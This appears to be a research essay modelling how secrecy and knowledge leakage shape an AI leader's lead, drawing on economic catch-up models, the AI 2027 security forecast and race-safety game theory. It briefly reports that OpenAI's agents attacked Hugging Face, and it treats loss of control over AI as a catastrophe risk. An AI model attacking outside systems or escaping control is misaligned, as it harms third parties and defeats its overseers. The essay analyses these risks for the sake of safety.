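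The true limit is probably lower, because followers may switch to another source, as Chinese developers reportedly did when they moved from Claude to GPT-6 Astra. Suppose half of the leak can be closed, but followers recover a quarter of that half through the routes that remain open. The leak rate then falls to 62.5 percent of its original value, and the lead grows to 9.6 months instead of 12.

Secrecy that slows the leader's research widens its lead only if the reduction in leakage outweighs the lost speed. If half of the leak is closable and perfect security reduces the leader's speed from 1 to 0.6, the settled gap is 0.4/0.067, or six units, the same as without the security. A leader in this position could therefore accept a slowdown of up to 40 percent without shrinking the gap. If security halved its speed, the gap would shrink to 4.5 units.

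The larger the share of the leak that security can close, the more the leader can slow down and still break even. If perfect security could close nine-tenths of the leak, the leader would break even at a speed of 0.28. But its research would then be barely faster than the follower's, and it could lose the lead if the estimate of the follower's speed were even slightly too low. The break-even speed also applies only to the settled gap, which takes years to reach when the leak is that small. A leader that needs a wide gap within a year or two can't give up nearly as much speed.

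### Accelerating research and a finish line

Constant speeds poorly describe a race in which AI speeds up AI research. Gan's full model runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering (0 on its capability scale) to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field (1). With the same computing power, research in the model is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0.

Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A leader at full speed needs 18 months to cover the whole scale, with the second half taking only about three months.

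To fit the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time, the leak rate in this model must be 10.6 percent a month, with 81 percent of the follower's initial progress coming from spillovers. If the whole period takes 36 months instead of 18, the figures are 11.2 and 82 percent. The estimate therefore depends very little on how fast AI develops, but it depends fully on the AI Futures Project's two judgments. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any country's abilities.

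Halving the leak rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, compared with 16.5 months under the constant-speed formula. The estimate is lower because the follower's own research capacity more than doubles in 15 months, so it loses less when the spillovers shrink. For the same reason, Gan's formula for a follower that receives nothing from the leader gives a catch-up time of about 20 months instead of 30.

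Gan compares halving the leak with two changes that represent chip restrictions. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter gives a catch-up time of 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity gives 13.3 months. Halving the leak is the most effective of the three, but the changes differ in size, and Gan doesn't model what any of them would cost or whether a government or company could achieve it.

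In the full model, the race also ends when one side reaches the top of the scale, so the lead at that point matters and an unlimited gap has no practical meaning. The next table compares the leads after 18 months, when the leader finishes. The full model's leads come from solving Gan's equations forward in time with the published parameters.

| Leak rate | Lead after 18 months with constant speeds | Lead at the finish in the full model |
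|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 6 months | about 5 months |
| halved | 10 months | about 8 months |
| cut by nine-tenths | 18 months | about 15 months |
| zero | 20 months | about 19 months |

When the leader finishes, the follower is about a third of the way up the scale if the leak is unchanged, but still just short of the bottom, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, if there is no leak. Near-total secrecy could therefore separate the two sides by a whole stage of AI development, even though the race is far too short for the gap to approach the value it would eventually settle at.

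Halving the leak adds only about three months to the lead at the finish, and cutting it from half to a tenth of its original level adds about seven more. Halving the leak would double the settled gap, but the lead at the finish grows by much less because the race ends before the gap settles. If the leader's security improves only in the last three months before the finish, the leak will already have brought the follower most of the way to where it would have been without the improvement.

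### An older model of catching up

Economists have long used a similar equation for countries. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), Nelson and Phelps proposed that a country's productivity grows faster the further it lies behind the best available technology, and that a better-educated population closes the gap faster.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, set out a version in which the follower also makes its own discoveries. Let R be the leader's productivity divided by the follower's. The leader's productivity grows at the rate g, and the follower's at

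a + c(R − 1)

Here g and a are percentage growth rates, unlike the speeds in Gan's model, and c is the catch-up coefficient, which plays the part of the leak rate. The two sides grow equally fast when

R = 1 + (g − a)/c

As c approaches zero, R grows without limit if g is greater than a, which agrees with Gan's model. But the two models disagree about what happens while c is still falling. Suppose the efficiency of the leader's methods triples every year, about the rate the RAND report gives for language models. The leader's methods are then 1.73 times as efficient as those of a follower six months behind. If a fifth of the follower's growth comes from its own work, c has to be about 10 percent a month to keep the gap at six months.

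| Leak | Settled lead, Gan's constant speeds | Settled lead, Nelson-Phelps | Catch-up time from a six-month lead, Gan's constant speeds | Catch-up time, Nelson-Phelps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| halved | 12 months | 10 months | 16.5 months | 17 months |
| cut by nine-tenths | 60 months | 23 months | 25 months | 26 months |
| zero | no limit | no limit | 30 months | 30 months |

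The catch-up times are almost the same in both models, so they are more dependable than the settled leads, which differ widely once the leak is small. In the Nelson-Phelps model, a leader 23 months ahead has methods about eight times as efficient as the follower's. The gap is then about seven times the follower's own efficiency, so spillovers of 1 percent of the gap each month raise that efficiency by about 7 percent. A small leak therefore keeps a distant follower much closer than it does in Gan's model. When the leak is zero, the lead grows by 0.8 months every month in both models.

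Which model suits AI better depends partly on how one measures capability. Gan's constant-speed version fits if a leaked method adds a fixed number of points on a test, while the Nelson-Phelps version fits if the method multiplies the follower's efficiency in proportion to how far behind the follower was. A leader that relied on Gan's version when the Nelson-Phelps version was correct would greatly overestimate what it gains by cutting the leak rate from a half to a tenth.

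Both models assume that a follower can absorb whatever reaches it. Benhabib and Spiegel also examine a logistic version, which multiplies the spillover term by the follower's productivity as a share of the leader's, so that a follower far behind makes less use of what it receives. The follower then keeps up only if c is greater than g − a. Otherwise it falls further and further behind, even though knowledge is still leaking.

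In the example, a follower six months behind would need a c of about 17 percent a month in the logistic version. Halving c would extend the lead to about 20 months, more than triple the original, so the rule that halving the leak at most doubles the lead no longer holds. Even without near-total secrecy, the gap would grow without limit if c fell by more than about 58 percent.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions against productivity growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 and found more support for the logistic one. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years.

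This is evidence that followers can keep falling further behind a leader even when its knowledge is freely available. But those countries had hardly any educated workers, whereas the main followers in AI have chips, data and experienced researchers. DeepSeek's reproduction of o1 within about four months suggests that a follower six months behind can absorb most of what it learns. The logistic version may matter if a lead grows to several years, or if a follower lacks the chips to use the methods that reach it. The leak rate can also fall as the lead grows because the leader's security improves, which would have a similar effect.

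### Followers with more computing power

Secrecy is least effective against a follower that could do most of the research itself. Gan varies how much research the follower does itself, but always starts the follower six months behind the leader and moving at the same speed.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from spillovers | Its research capacity compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
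|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| none | 0.71 | 6.0 months |

A follower with half of the leader's computing power has 0.71 of the leader's research capacity, which is enough to keep pace without any spillovers. The leader had that same capacity six months earlier, so the follower needs exactly six months to repeat the leader's last six months of work. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. Security could not lengthen the catch-up time in either case, because there is no leak to close.

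The follower in Gan's main scenario is far from this position. Its research capacity of 0.13 is what it would have if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power and used it as well as the leader does. That seems very low for a serious competitor. Either the follower's research is much less effective than its chips would allow, or one of the two judgments behind the calculation is wrong, in which case the real leak and all of the gains from secrecy are smaller.

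A follower can also close the same lead sooner if it has more computing power. If both sides pause development but keep installing chips, the follower could later restart in secret with more capacity. Gan calculates that the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months at the start of such a pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. With no leak, the same equations give about 20 months, 13 months and 7.7 months. Perfect secrecy would therefore add about eight months to the catch-up time at the start of the pause but only about two after two years, even though the capability gap stays the same.

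### When the leader is slower than the follower's own research

If v is less than a, the settled gap is negative, so the follower overtakes if the race goes on long enough. Stopping the leak delays this but can't prevent it. Suppose the follower in the example builds enough data centres to raise its own research speed to 1.2, while the leader stays at 1. With the original leak of 13.3 percent, the follower overtakes after 12 months. With no leak, it gains 0.2 units a month and overtakes after 30 months.

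If the race has a finish line, this delay can be long enough for the leader to win. A leader that would finish in 18 months loses with the original leak but wins by 2.4 units without one. Secrecy can't protect a slower leader forever, but it may decide the race when the end is near. In a long race, the leader would do better to find ways to speed up.

A leader can also fall below the follower's speed by choice, for example by moving chips from research to safety work or to serving customers. In Gan's main scenario, a leader at full speed uses half of its computing power for capability research, and it could cut that share to about 0.86 percent before the follower's own research became faster.

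The leader has this much room only because the follower has so little research capacity in the model. If the follower had half the leader's research capacity, the leader would have to spend at least 12.5 percent of its computing power on capability research. Staying above this minimum keeps the follower from overtaking, but the gap can still shrink to almost nothing, and a single theft could then put the follower in front.

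### What happens to the follower's research when the leak stops

All the calculations so far hold the follower's own research speed fixed while the leak rate changes. But if copying the leader stopped being useful, a real follower could move the people and chips it used for copying to original research.

Benhabib and Spiegel describe a simple version of this choice. In the Nelson-Phelps model, the return on imitation is proportional to the gap and to the catch-up coefficient, while the return on innovation doesn't depend on either. A follower that wants to grow as fast as possible therefore puts all its skilled people into imitation when the gap is above a threshold, and all of them into innovation when it is below. Lowering the catch-up coefficient raises the threshold, so a follower that had been imitating may switch to innovation.

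The follower's research speed while knowledge is leaking is therefore a poor guide to what it could do alone, and a leader should not be surprised if that speed changes when the leak stops. In the example, the follower's speed of 0.2 may partly reflect a sensible decision to copy. If it rose to 0.4 once the leak stopped, the gap would widen by 0.6 units a month instead of 0.8, and the catch-up time from a gap of six units would be 15 months instead of 30, only three months more than with the leak open and the follower still copying.

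## When secrecy improves as the lead grows

Gan treats the leak rate as a constant, so a leader in that model can lower it only through some separate effort. But if better AI improves the leader's security, a larger lead lowers the leak rate, which helps the lead grow further. Whether the lead ever stops growing depends on how quickly security improves as the lead widens.

### A leak rate that falls as the gap widens

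Take the running example again, with v = 1 and a = 0.2, so that a gap of 12 units is a 12-month lead. Suppose that a leader with no lead at all would have a leak rate of 13.3 percent a month, and that the rate halves with every H months of lead. At a gap of G, the gap then changes each month by

0.8 − 0.133 × G × 2^(−G/H)

The 0.8 is the difference between the two sides' own research speeds, and the rest is spillovers of knowledge to the follower. As the lead grows, spillovers first rise, because there is more to learn and the leader's security has barely improved. They later fall, because the leak rate falls faster than the lead grows. The lead can stop growing only if spillovers peak at 0.8 units a month or more.

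If the leak halves with every 12 months of lead, spillovers peak at 0.85 units a month and equal 0.8 at gaps of 12 and 24. Between those gaps, the follower receives more than 0.8 and gains ground, so the gap shrinks back to 12. Beyond 24, it receives less, and the gap grows without limit. A leader whose gap has settled at 12 could push it past 24 with slightly more than 15 months of total secrecy, then return to its usual security and still pull away. A theft that cut the gap from 26 to 20 would cause it to shrink back to 12.

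If the leak halves with every 10 months of lead, spillovers never exceed 0.71 units a month. That is too little to stop the lead from growing, so it grows without limit from any starting point. The lead can level off only if the leak takes more than 11.3 months of lead to halve.

| How the leak rate depends on the lead | Gap after 18 months | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
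| constant at 13.3% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| halves every 12 months of lead | 8.7 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 12 |
| halves every 10 months of lead | 9.5 | 14 | 20 | no limit |
| halves every 5 months of lead | 14.6 | 44 | 92 | no limit |
| zero from the start | 20.4 | 54 | 102 | no limit |

All five races start with a gap of six months. After 18 months, the lead that will settle at 12 months and the lead that will run away differ by less than a month, so an outside observer could not tell the two races apart. Just above the threshold, a runaway lead takes many years to become large. The feedback matters in a short race only if security improves much more with each month of lead, as in the fourth row.

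The threshold also depends on whether the 13.3 percent is the leak rate at today's six-month lead or at no lead. If it is the rate at six months, today's security already includes the benefit of that lead, and the gap settles at six months. The leader would then have to be about 38 months ahead before it pulled away if the leak rate halves with every 12 months of additional lead, or 12 months ahead if it halves with every six.

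Leaks that security cannot stop have a much larger effect. Suppose the leak halves with every 10 months of lead, the case without a resting point, but a tenth of the original leak remains whatever the leader does. The gap then settles at about 12.6. If half of the original leak remains, the gap settles at about 7.5, barely above where it started. At constant speeds, any remaining leak prevents the gap from growing forever. To gain a runaway lead, the leader must therefore close nearly every route by which knowledge leaks, including those through its own products.

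Nobody has measured how the leader's security changes as its lead grows. One reason to expect it to improve is that AI's cyber skills are growing rapidly. At the pace AISI measured, a 12-month lead would let the leader's model handle tasks nearly six times as long as the attacker's model can. But a wider lead also makes the leader's secrets more valuable, so a state might move from routine operations to top-priority ones with a hundred times the budget. The leak rate could then rise with the lead, at least for a while.

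### A faster leader and leaks at human speed

A leader can also pull away without improving its security if AI speeds up its research and knowledge still leaks at the old pace. The settled gap from the constant-leak model, (v − a)/δ, shows the effect of a tenfold speed-up.

| Case | Settled gap | Lead at the new speed |
|---|---|---|
| original speeds | 6 units | 6 months |
| both sides' research 10 times as fast, leak rate unchanged | 60 units | 6 months |
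| only the leader's research 10 times as fast, leak rate unchanged | 73.5 units | 7.4 months |
| both sides' research and the leak rate 10 times as fast | 6 units | 0.6 months |

The follower in the second row is still six months behind, but those six months contain ten times as much progress. An Effective Altruism Forum post on poorer countries' slow adoption of AI, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill. The riders stay the same number of seconds apart, but the distance between them grows as the leader accelerates.

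In the last row, copying speeds up as much as research does, and the leader gains nothing. The main disagreement in a debate about whether one country could outgrow all the others was over which row is closest to the truth.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, begins with economic growth. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to make more of them, which produce more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. By the time an economy of 60 has grown to 600, an economy of 40 has grown only to 100. The larger economy has gone from 60 to 86 percent of the total without taking anything from the smaller one.

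Davidson considers diffusion the most serious of several objections. A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He doubts that a leader could easily stop this, since others can learn from its announcements, train on its models' answers, and take apart any physical product it sells. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign firms build new technology abroad. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. A single company could more easily refuse trades that spread its knowledge, but he doubts that it could outgrow the world.

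In the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied that blocking diffusion would take hardly any effort. He argued that people leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If the leader is making progress 100 times as fast as normal, its rivals still need about as long as before to study a new product and build their own version, and by then the product is obsolete. He also expected leaks to stop, since no humans would know the important secrets and the leader could prevent its AI systems from passing them on.

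Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small minority of diffusion. He considered OpenAI's publicity about o1 more important. He also saw no reason why AI would speed up copying less than invention, because a copier has the same kind of AI and starts with clues.

Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about the follower. Kokotajlo pictured a leader with superintelligent AI facing rivals with only human engineers, while Davidson pictured China six months behind, with Chinese and American AI both in use across Europe. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost 100 times if the followers had equally good AI. But he estimated from AI 2027 that a project six months behind would do research at about a hundredth of the leader's speed. Davidson worked out that a six-month lead could then mean a millionfold advantage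 in effective computing, or roughly a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He conceded that a follower with AI that far behind might not be able to copy in time.

The two largely agree about a very fast race in which the follower has much worse AI. They disagree more about how much access followers will have to the leader's AI. Competing American companies might sell foreign firms AI good enough to copy American technology, whereas Kokotajlo expects the leader to keep its best systems to itself.

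Current evidence supports each of them for different routes. Job changes and conversations spread knowledge at human speed. At 100 times the normal pace, the leader would make 33 years' worth of progress in the four months that DeepSeek took to reproduce o1. However, distillation is already largely automated, and a follower that uses the leader's model for its own AI research speeds up along with the leader. Diffusion is therefore unlikely to stay at human speed while the leader sells its best model, but it could if the leader stops selling it.

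### The forecast in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a 2025 scenario that follows a fictional American leader and its Chinese rival through the end of 2027. Its *Security Forecast*, by Dean, gives dated estimates of both sides' security. It splits RAND's security levels into one scale for model weights and one for secrets, meaning recent algorithmic insights. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its best model within two months. For secrets, it must have the same chance of keeping that attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes of secrets from the past month.

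| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights level, American leader | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Weights level, Chinese follower | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Secrets level, American leader | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Secrets level, Chinese follower | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| American staff with access to the newest secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
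| Of these, passing secrets to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed-up of American AI research from AI | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Speed-up of Chinese AI research from AI | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |

The leader's protection of its secrets rises from level 2 to level 5 in the same year that AI makes its research a thousand times faster. AI does enough of the research that the company can cut off 95 percent of the people who had access, and by August its models can do as much hacking in a working day as 250 top experts. Dean attributes the final step to level 5 mainly to superhuman AI surveillance and security decisions, along with relocating researchers and isolating networks. His table shows that step finished by December 2027, but his text puts it in 2028.

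In Dean's scenario, most of the earlier improvement in security comes from fear, government help and keeping research at a single site, rather than from a lead in AI. In early 2027 China steals the weights of the leader's best model. The American government learns of the theft within a month and helps the company move from security level 3 to level 5, which still takes about a year. The follower has worse AI, but it protects its weights better than the leader does in April and its secrets better in August, because it has gathered its research at one site and fears American sabotage. The leader's better AI gives it the advantage in secrecy only at the end of the year.

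Dean's estimates rest partly on small polls at security workshops. Of 27 participants, 21 agreed that a state would probably steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. Only six thought that a government with a budget of over $100 billion could bring a whole AI project to level 5 within six months. Ten participants in a later poll gave an average chance of about 42 percent that a very large American computing cluster would reach level 5 before 2028. Dean raised this figure because his scenario has unusually fast AI progress and early government involvement.

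As of December 2026, only the first part of the forecast can be compared with events. Dean's table matches the July 2025 assessment that no company had reached level 3. There is no public assessment of whether the leaders have since reached level 3 for weights, or public count of the people who can see their newest secrets.

Dean's forecast for research speed looks accurate so far. He expected AI to double the pace of research by December 2026, and METR's October estimate for Anthropic is close to that, although METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI.

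AI that helps attackers may have arrived earlier than forecast. Dean forecast that models in December 2026 could complete half of the hacking tasks that take a team of five experts five hours (25 hours of work). A model already finished The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, in the spring. That is a narrow test of the forecast, but GPT-6 Astra has since solved Zero Energy, which is much harder.

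Dean also expected China to begin merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026. There is no public sign of that, and Anthropic's September report describes seven separate Chinese developers. No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading developer's model weights either, but Dean didn't expect that until early 2027, and such a theft might stay secret.

### RAND's model of lasting economic dominance

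Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, asks when an early lead in AI becomes self-reinforcing. The model follows three gaps between a leading and a trailing economy, all measured in logarithms: technology (x), deployment of AI in the economy (z) and hardware (h). Once the leader's initial head start has faded and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

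technology: λₓx + βz

deployment: ρx + λ_z z

hardware: μy + λₕh

where y is the income gap. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If hardware runs short, it limits how much AI the leader can deploy.

Diffusion affects the technology gap through λₓ. When λₓ is negative, knowledge flowing to the follower shrinks the gap. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. When λₓ is positive, the gap widens on its own, because better AI speeds up the invention of still better AI.

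With plentiful hardware, the two sides converge only if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ. Suppose λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.1. Then λₓλ_z is 0.04 and βρ is 0.01, so the gaps close. If better secrecy weakened diffusion until λₓ was −0.05, both products would be 0.01 and the gaps would no longer close. With no diffusion, λₓ would be zero, and any positive feedback between technology and deployment would make the gaps grow. In this model, secrecy can therefore make a temporary lead permanent even if the level of secrecy doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

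Sytsma keeps diffusion independent of the gap but discusses a version in which catch-up gets stronger as the gap widens, because trailing developers have more to gain from imitation. This is the opposite of the feedback in which a larger lead improves security. It would make runaway leads rarer, and gaps that would otherwise grow without limit would become very large but finite. No data yet show which effect is stronger for AI.

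The two economies converged in about 21 percent of 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. λₓ was positive in 96 percent of those cases. In nearly all the rest, the gap came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

These shares depend heavily on the range of values used for λₓ, which was equally likely to fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50. As a result, about five-eighths of the simulations had a self-reinforcing technology gap from the outset, and all of those diverged. Of the rest, where diffusion operated, more than half converged and only about one in 20 reached a hundredfold gap. The simulations show that permanent dominance is possible under many assumptions, but they don't measure how likely it is.

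The model also assumes much slower diffusion than the earlier example. Even at its fastest, diffusion in the model takes more than two years to halve the technology gap. In the earlier example, with a leak rate of 13.3 percent a month, the gap's distance from its settled value halves in about five months. Both figures could be right, because Sytsma's technology gap covers whole economies, where imitation is slower than among AI laboratories.

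Sytsma also tested policies that a follower might adopt once the leader's income was five times its own, such as cutting the leader's access to chips and supply chains. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. A follower that waits for proof that the lead is self-reinforcing may therefore act too late.

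### What could stop the feedback

A leader's research may slow as the easier discoveries run out. In the example where the leak halves every 10 months of lead, a drop in the leader's speed from 1 to 0.9 restores a resting point, at a gap of about 12.4. But if the gap has already passed about 16.7, the slower leader still pulls away. Davidson expects that once AI software improvements hit such limits, followers will reach roughly equal AI and have years to catch up economically. Kokotajlo thinks the leader would by then have used its advantage to build robots and factories too quickly for followers to catch up. They disagree partly about how fast machines can build other machines, and neither has direct evidence on this.

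Security also improves more slowly than AI, because shielded buildings and suitable chips take years to build. Suppose the leader's AI is good enough to justify total secrecy at the start of an 18-month race, but the protection takes a year to put in place. At constant speeds, the gap stays at six for that year and grows to 10.8 by the end. With protection from the start, it would reach 20.4. Dean assumed a similar delay even with superhuman cybersecurity AI and a government effort. The delay does more harm in a fast race, because the leader leaks more of its total progress during each month of waiting.

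Followers may also have taken what they need before the leader's security improves. A stolen model that can do research raises the follower's research speed for as long as it remains useful. If that speed rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in the example with a halving every 10 months, the gap would settle at about 7.7 instead of growing without limit. The leader would have to be more than 24 units ahead before secrecy could let the gap keep growing.

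Stolen knowledge loses value, however, as the leader advances. In Dean's scenario, China's research is about four-fifths as fast as America's in April 2027, soon after the theft. By August it is two-fifths as fast and by December one-fifth, although American sabotage accounts for part of the decline.

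## How the leader and its rivals would act under near-total secrecy

The models so far mostly treat each side's effort as fixed, but both sides would act differently if knowledge nearly stopped leaking from the leader to the follower. A leader with a more secure lead could slow down to make its systems safer, or it could keep up its pace. A follower cut off from the leader's methods would look for other ways to compete, and it might no longer know how far behind it was.

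### Spending a safer lead on caution

Gan adds a risk of catastrophe to the race, meaning a disastrous failure of AI or a loss of control over it. Some of the risk comes from using a capable model, and the rest from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research lowers both. In the main scenario, a leader that races to the top of the capability scale without a rival has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. That figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan also uses a lower figure of 25 percent, so the differences between the rows below matter more than the levels.

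| What the leader does | Leak | Chance of catastrophe from either side |
|---|---|---|
| races at full speed | unchanged | 80% |
| races at full speed | zero | 75% |
| pauses for 12 months and gives the chips to customers | unchanged | 71% |
| pauses for 12 months and does safety research | unchanged | 29% |
| pauses for 12 months and does safety research | halved | 25% |
| pauses for 15 months and does safety research | halved | 18% |

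The second row follows from Gan's equations. In the model, without a leak, the follower is still too weak to cause a catastrophe when the leader finishes.

With the original leak, the leader can pause for at most 12 months and stay ahead. Halving the leak allows about three more months and cuts the risk by 11.2 points. The longer pause accounts for 6.9 of those points, and the other 4.4 also apply only if the leader pauses for a year. Even with perfect secrecy, a leader that never pauses cuts the risk by only about five points. Secrecy therefore makes this race safer mainly by giving the leader more time, which helps only if the leader uses it for safety.

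The timing of a slowdown matters too. A rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The rule delays the leader near the top of the scale, where both sides' models are most dangerous and the follower has time to draw close. Keeping capability research at 5 percent of computing power and safety at 25 percent throughout lowers the chance to 41 percent.

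A company may still prefer to race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety advances at its own steady pace. Once the more advanced company moves ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible.

Suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by 3 percent, a month of its rival's progress lowers them by 2 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. If being ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster below 0.5 percent a month, two evenly matched companies can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1.5 percent, racing whatever happens is no longer a stable strategy. Because the companies in this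 model count only their own lost profits, they would race at a risk of 0.4 percent a month, or nearly 5 percent a year, even if the disaster also killed many people.

### Safety knowledge behind the same walls

The risks in the table are based on the assumption that the first side to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to contain the other's. If it doesn't, secrecy only postpones the follower's most dangerous period, and the follower's own knowledge of safety matters much more. Gan calculates the chance of catastrophe when both sides continue to the top of the scale.

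| | Follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader's normal rate | Follower learns at the leader's normal rate | Follower learns half as fast but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for safety research as long as its lead allows | 94% | 62% | 47% |

Sharing half of the leader's safety progress halves the risk if the leader has paused, but helps little if both sides race, because the leader has then learned too little in time. All these figures are based on the original leak of capability knowledge. A follower slowed by secrecy would have more months for its own safety research, but also more months with dangerous models in use. Gan doesn't calculate the net effect.

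A leader's security could easily block safety findings along with everything else. To avoid this, the leader would have to share safety findings while keeping capability findings secret. This is possible in Gan's model because Gan assumes that safety knowledge never speeds up capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a counterexample. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI systems do what people want, and it became one of the methods that turned language models into popular products.

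A leader can release knowledge about dangers more easily than methods for removing them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Other developers can use such a report to check their own containment without learning how OpenAI trains its models. A leader could also share tests for dangerous behaviour, though a very specific test might reveal what its unreleased models can do.

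Safety methods that form part of training are the hardest to separate from capabilities, because a follower that adopts them may also get a more useful model. The leader could instead sell the result as a service, such as a model that monitors other developers' agents. Followers could then use it without seeing how it works, although they might try to distil it. Someone with access to the secret work would have to review each release. RAND's compartments place the same burden on researchers who write summaries for other teams.

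### Hidden progress and risk-taking

A developer that sells and publishes nothing hides its progress as well as its methods. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that hiding progress could make a race safer. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can neglect safety to go faster. The danger increases with more teams, greater enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge of one another's progress.

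In that model, the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states each have a fixed capability and choose a level of safety from 0 to 1, and each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety and otherwise brings disaster on both states. For each state, winning safely is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η measures enmity.

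If the better performer always wins and both states know that the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to 1. If each state knows only its own capability x, and every capability in the possible range is equally likely, each state chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), again up to 1. The next table applies these formulas to two hostile states, with η at 0.9.

| Capabilities of leader and follower | Chance of disaster if both are known | Chance of disaster if each is hidden from the other |
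|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 89% | 47% |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 44% | 47% |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 11% | 47% |

A leader that knows its rival is close behind gives up nearly all safety to stay ahead, while one that knows its rival is far behind can be careful. A leader that can't see its rival's progress takes the same risk however large its lead is. Mutual secrecy therefore makes a close race safer and a lopsided one more dangerous. If secrecy also widens the lead, as the earlier models predict, it makes the race more lopsided, which is where hidden progress does the most harm.

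The extra danger in the last row comes from the leader's ignorance of the follower. A leader that guards its own secrets but can still test its followers' released models would avoid some of that danger. Neither paper covers this one-sided case. Both also take capabilities as given, so they don't show how secrecy would change the lead.

Luck also affects whether secrecy is safer than openness. When a small advantage in performance does little to improve the odds of winning, states have less reason to sacrifice safety for it. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, hidden progress is safer on average than open progress only if a state with a performance advantage of 0.1 wins at least about 65 percent of the time. AI that speeds up its own development could turn small advantages into large ones, which would make luck matter less, but nobody has measured this.

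A state that wrongly believes it is far behind may build weapons rapidly to catch up, as the United States did in the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which hid its nuclear programme well enough that its rivals didn't start their own. An AI leader's secrecy could likewise cause followers to underestimate its lead and relax, or to overestimate it and panic.

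Even a known lead may not make a follower cautious. In the fully decisive case above, the follower's level of safety is only a tenth of the leader's. The follower never gets to use its technology in that case, but it sometimes would if luck played some part. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a trailing state holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it isn't very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds experimental evidence that falling behind leads to less safe development, though a simplified game is a weak guide to how governments behave.

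### What a shut-out follower could do

A follower that loses access to the leader's methods would have more reason both to spy and to do its own research. In the running example, the leader's gap grows from six units to 15.6 after a year without leaks. A theft that closed the whole gap would then give the follower more than 15 months of the leader's progress instead of six. Spies would also need to find out how advanced the leader is, which followers can now learn largely by testing its products.

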